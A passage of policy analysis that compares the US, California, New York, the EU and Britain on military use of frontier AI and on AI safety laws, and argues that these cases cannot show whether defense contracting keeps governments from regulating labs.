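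| Government | Uses frontier AI for defense | Home to a leading lab | Safety law for frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Yes | Yes | No |
| California | No | Yes | Since January 2026 |
| New York | No | No | From January 2027 |
| European Union | Left to member states | No, though Mistral is French | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Britain | Probably, extent unclear | Yes | No |

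The second and last columns of the table match almost perfectly, as the critics would predict, but the defense column is also nearly identical to what a column for "national government" would be. The table's two national governments are also the ones that conduct their own foreign policy, worry most about falling behind China and negotiate with other countries over trade. Anything that makes national governments cautious about regulating AI will therefore look like an effect of defense supply.

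There are also six possible explanations (defense supply, China, ideology, money, headquarters and market size), and five governments are too few to show how much each one matters. Many different combinations would fit the table equally well.

The governments' decisions aren't independent of one another either. Newsom presented SB 53 as a model "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then rewrote its law to match California's, the FRONTIER Act included parts of both, and Britain reportedly waited to see what Washington would do. If Congress had passed a strong law in 2024, California might never have passed its own, and the states would now look more lenient than the federal government for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon.

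Following one government over time avoids some of these problems, because its location and constitution stay the same. Between the summer of 2025 and the autumn of 2026, the Pentagon went from its first large contracts with frontier labs to agreements with eight companies for classified networks. Over the same period, Congress moved from debating a moratorium that offered nothing in return to drafting bills that would let the government block a model. The simplest version of the critics' theory predicts the opposite. But those months also included Mythos and the summer's break-ins, which may have pushed Congress toward regulation more than the military's growing reliance on the labs held it back.
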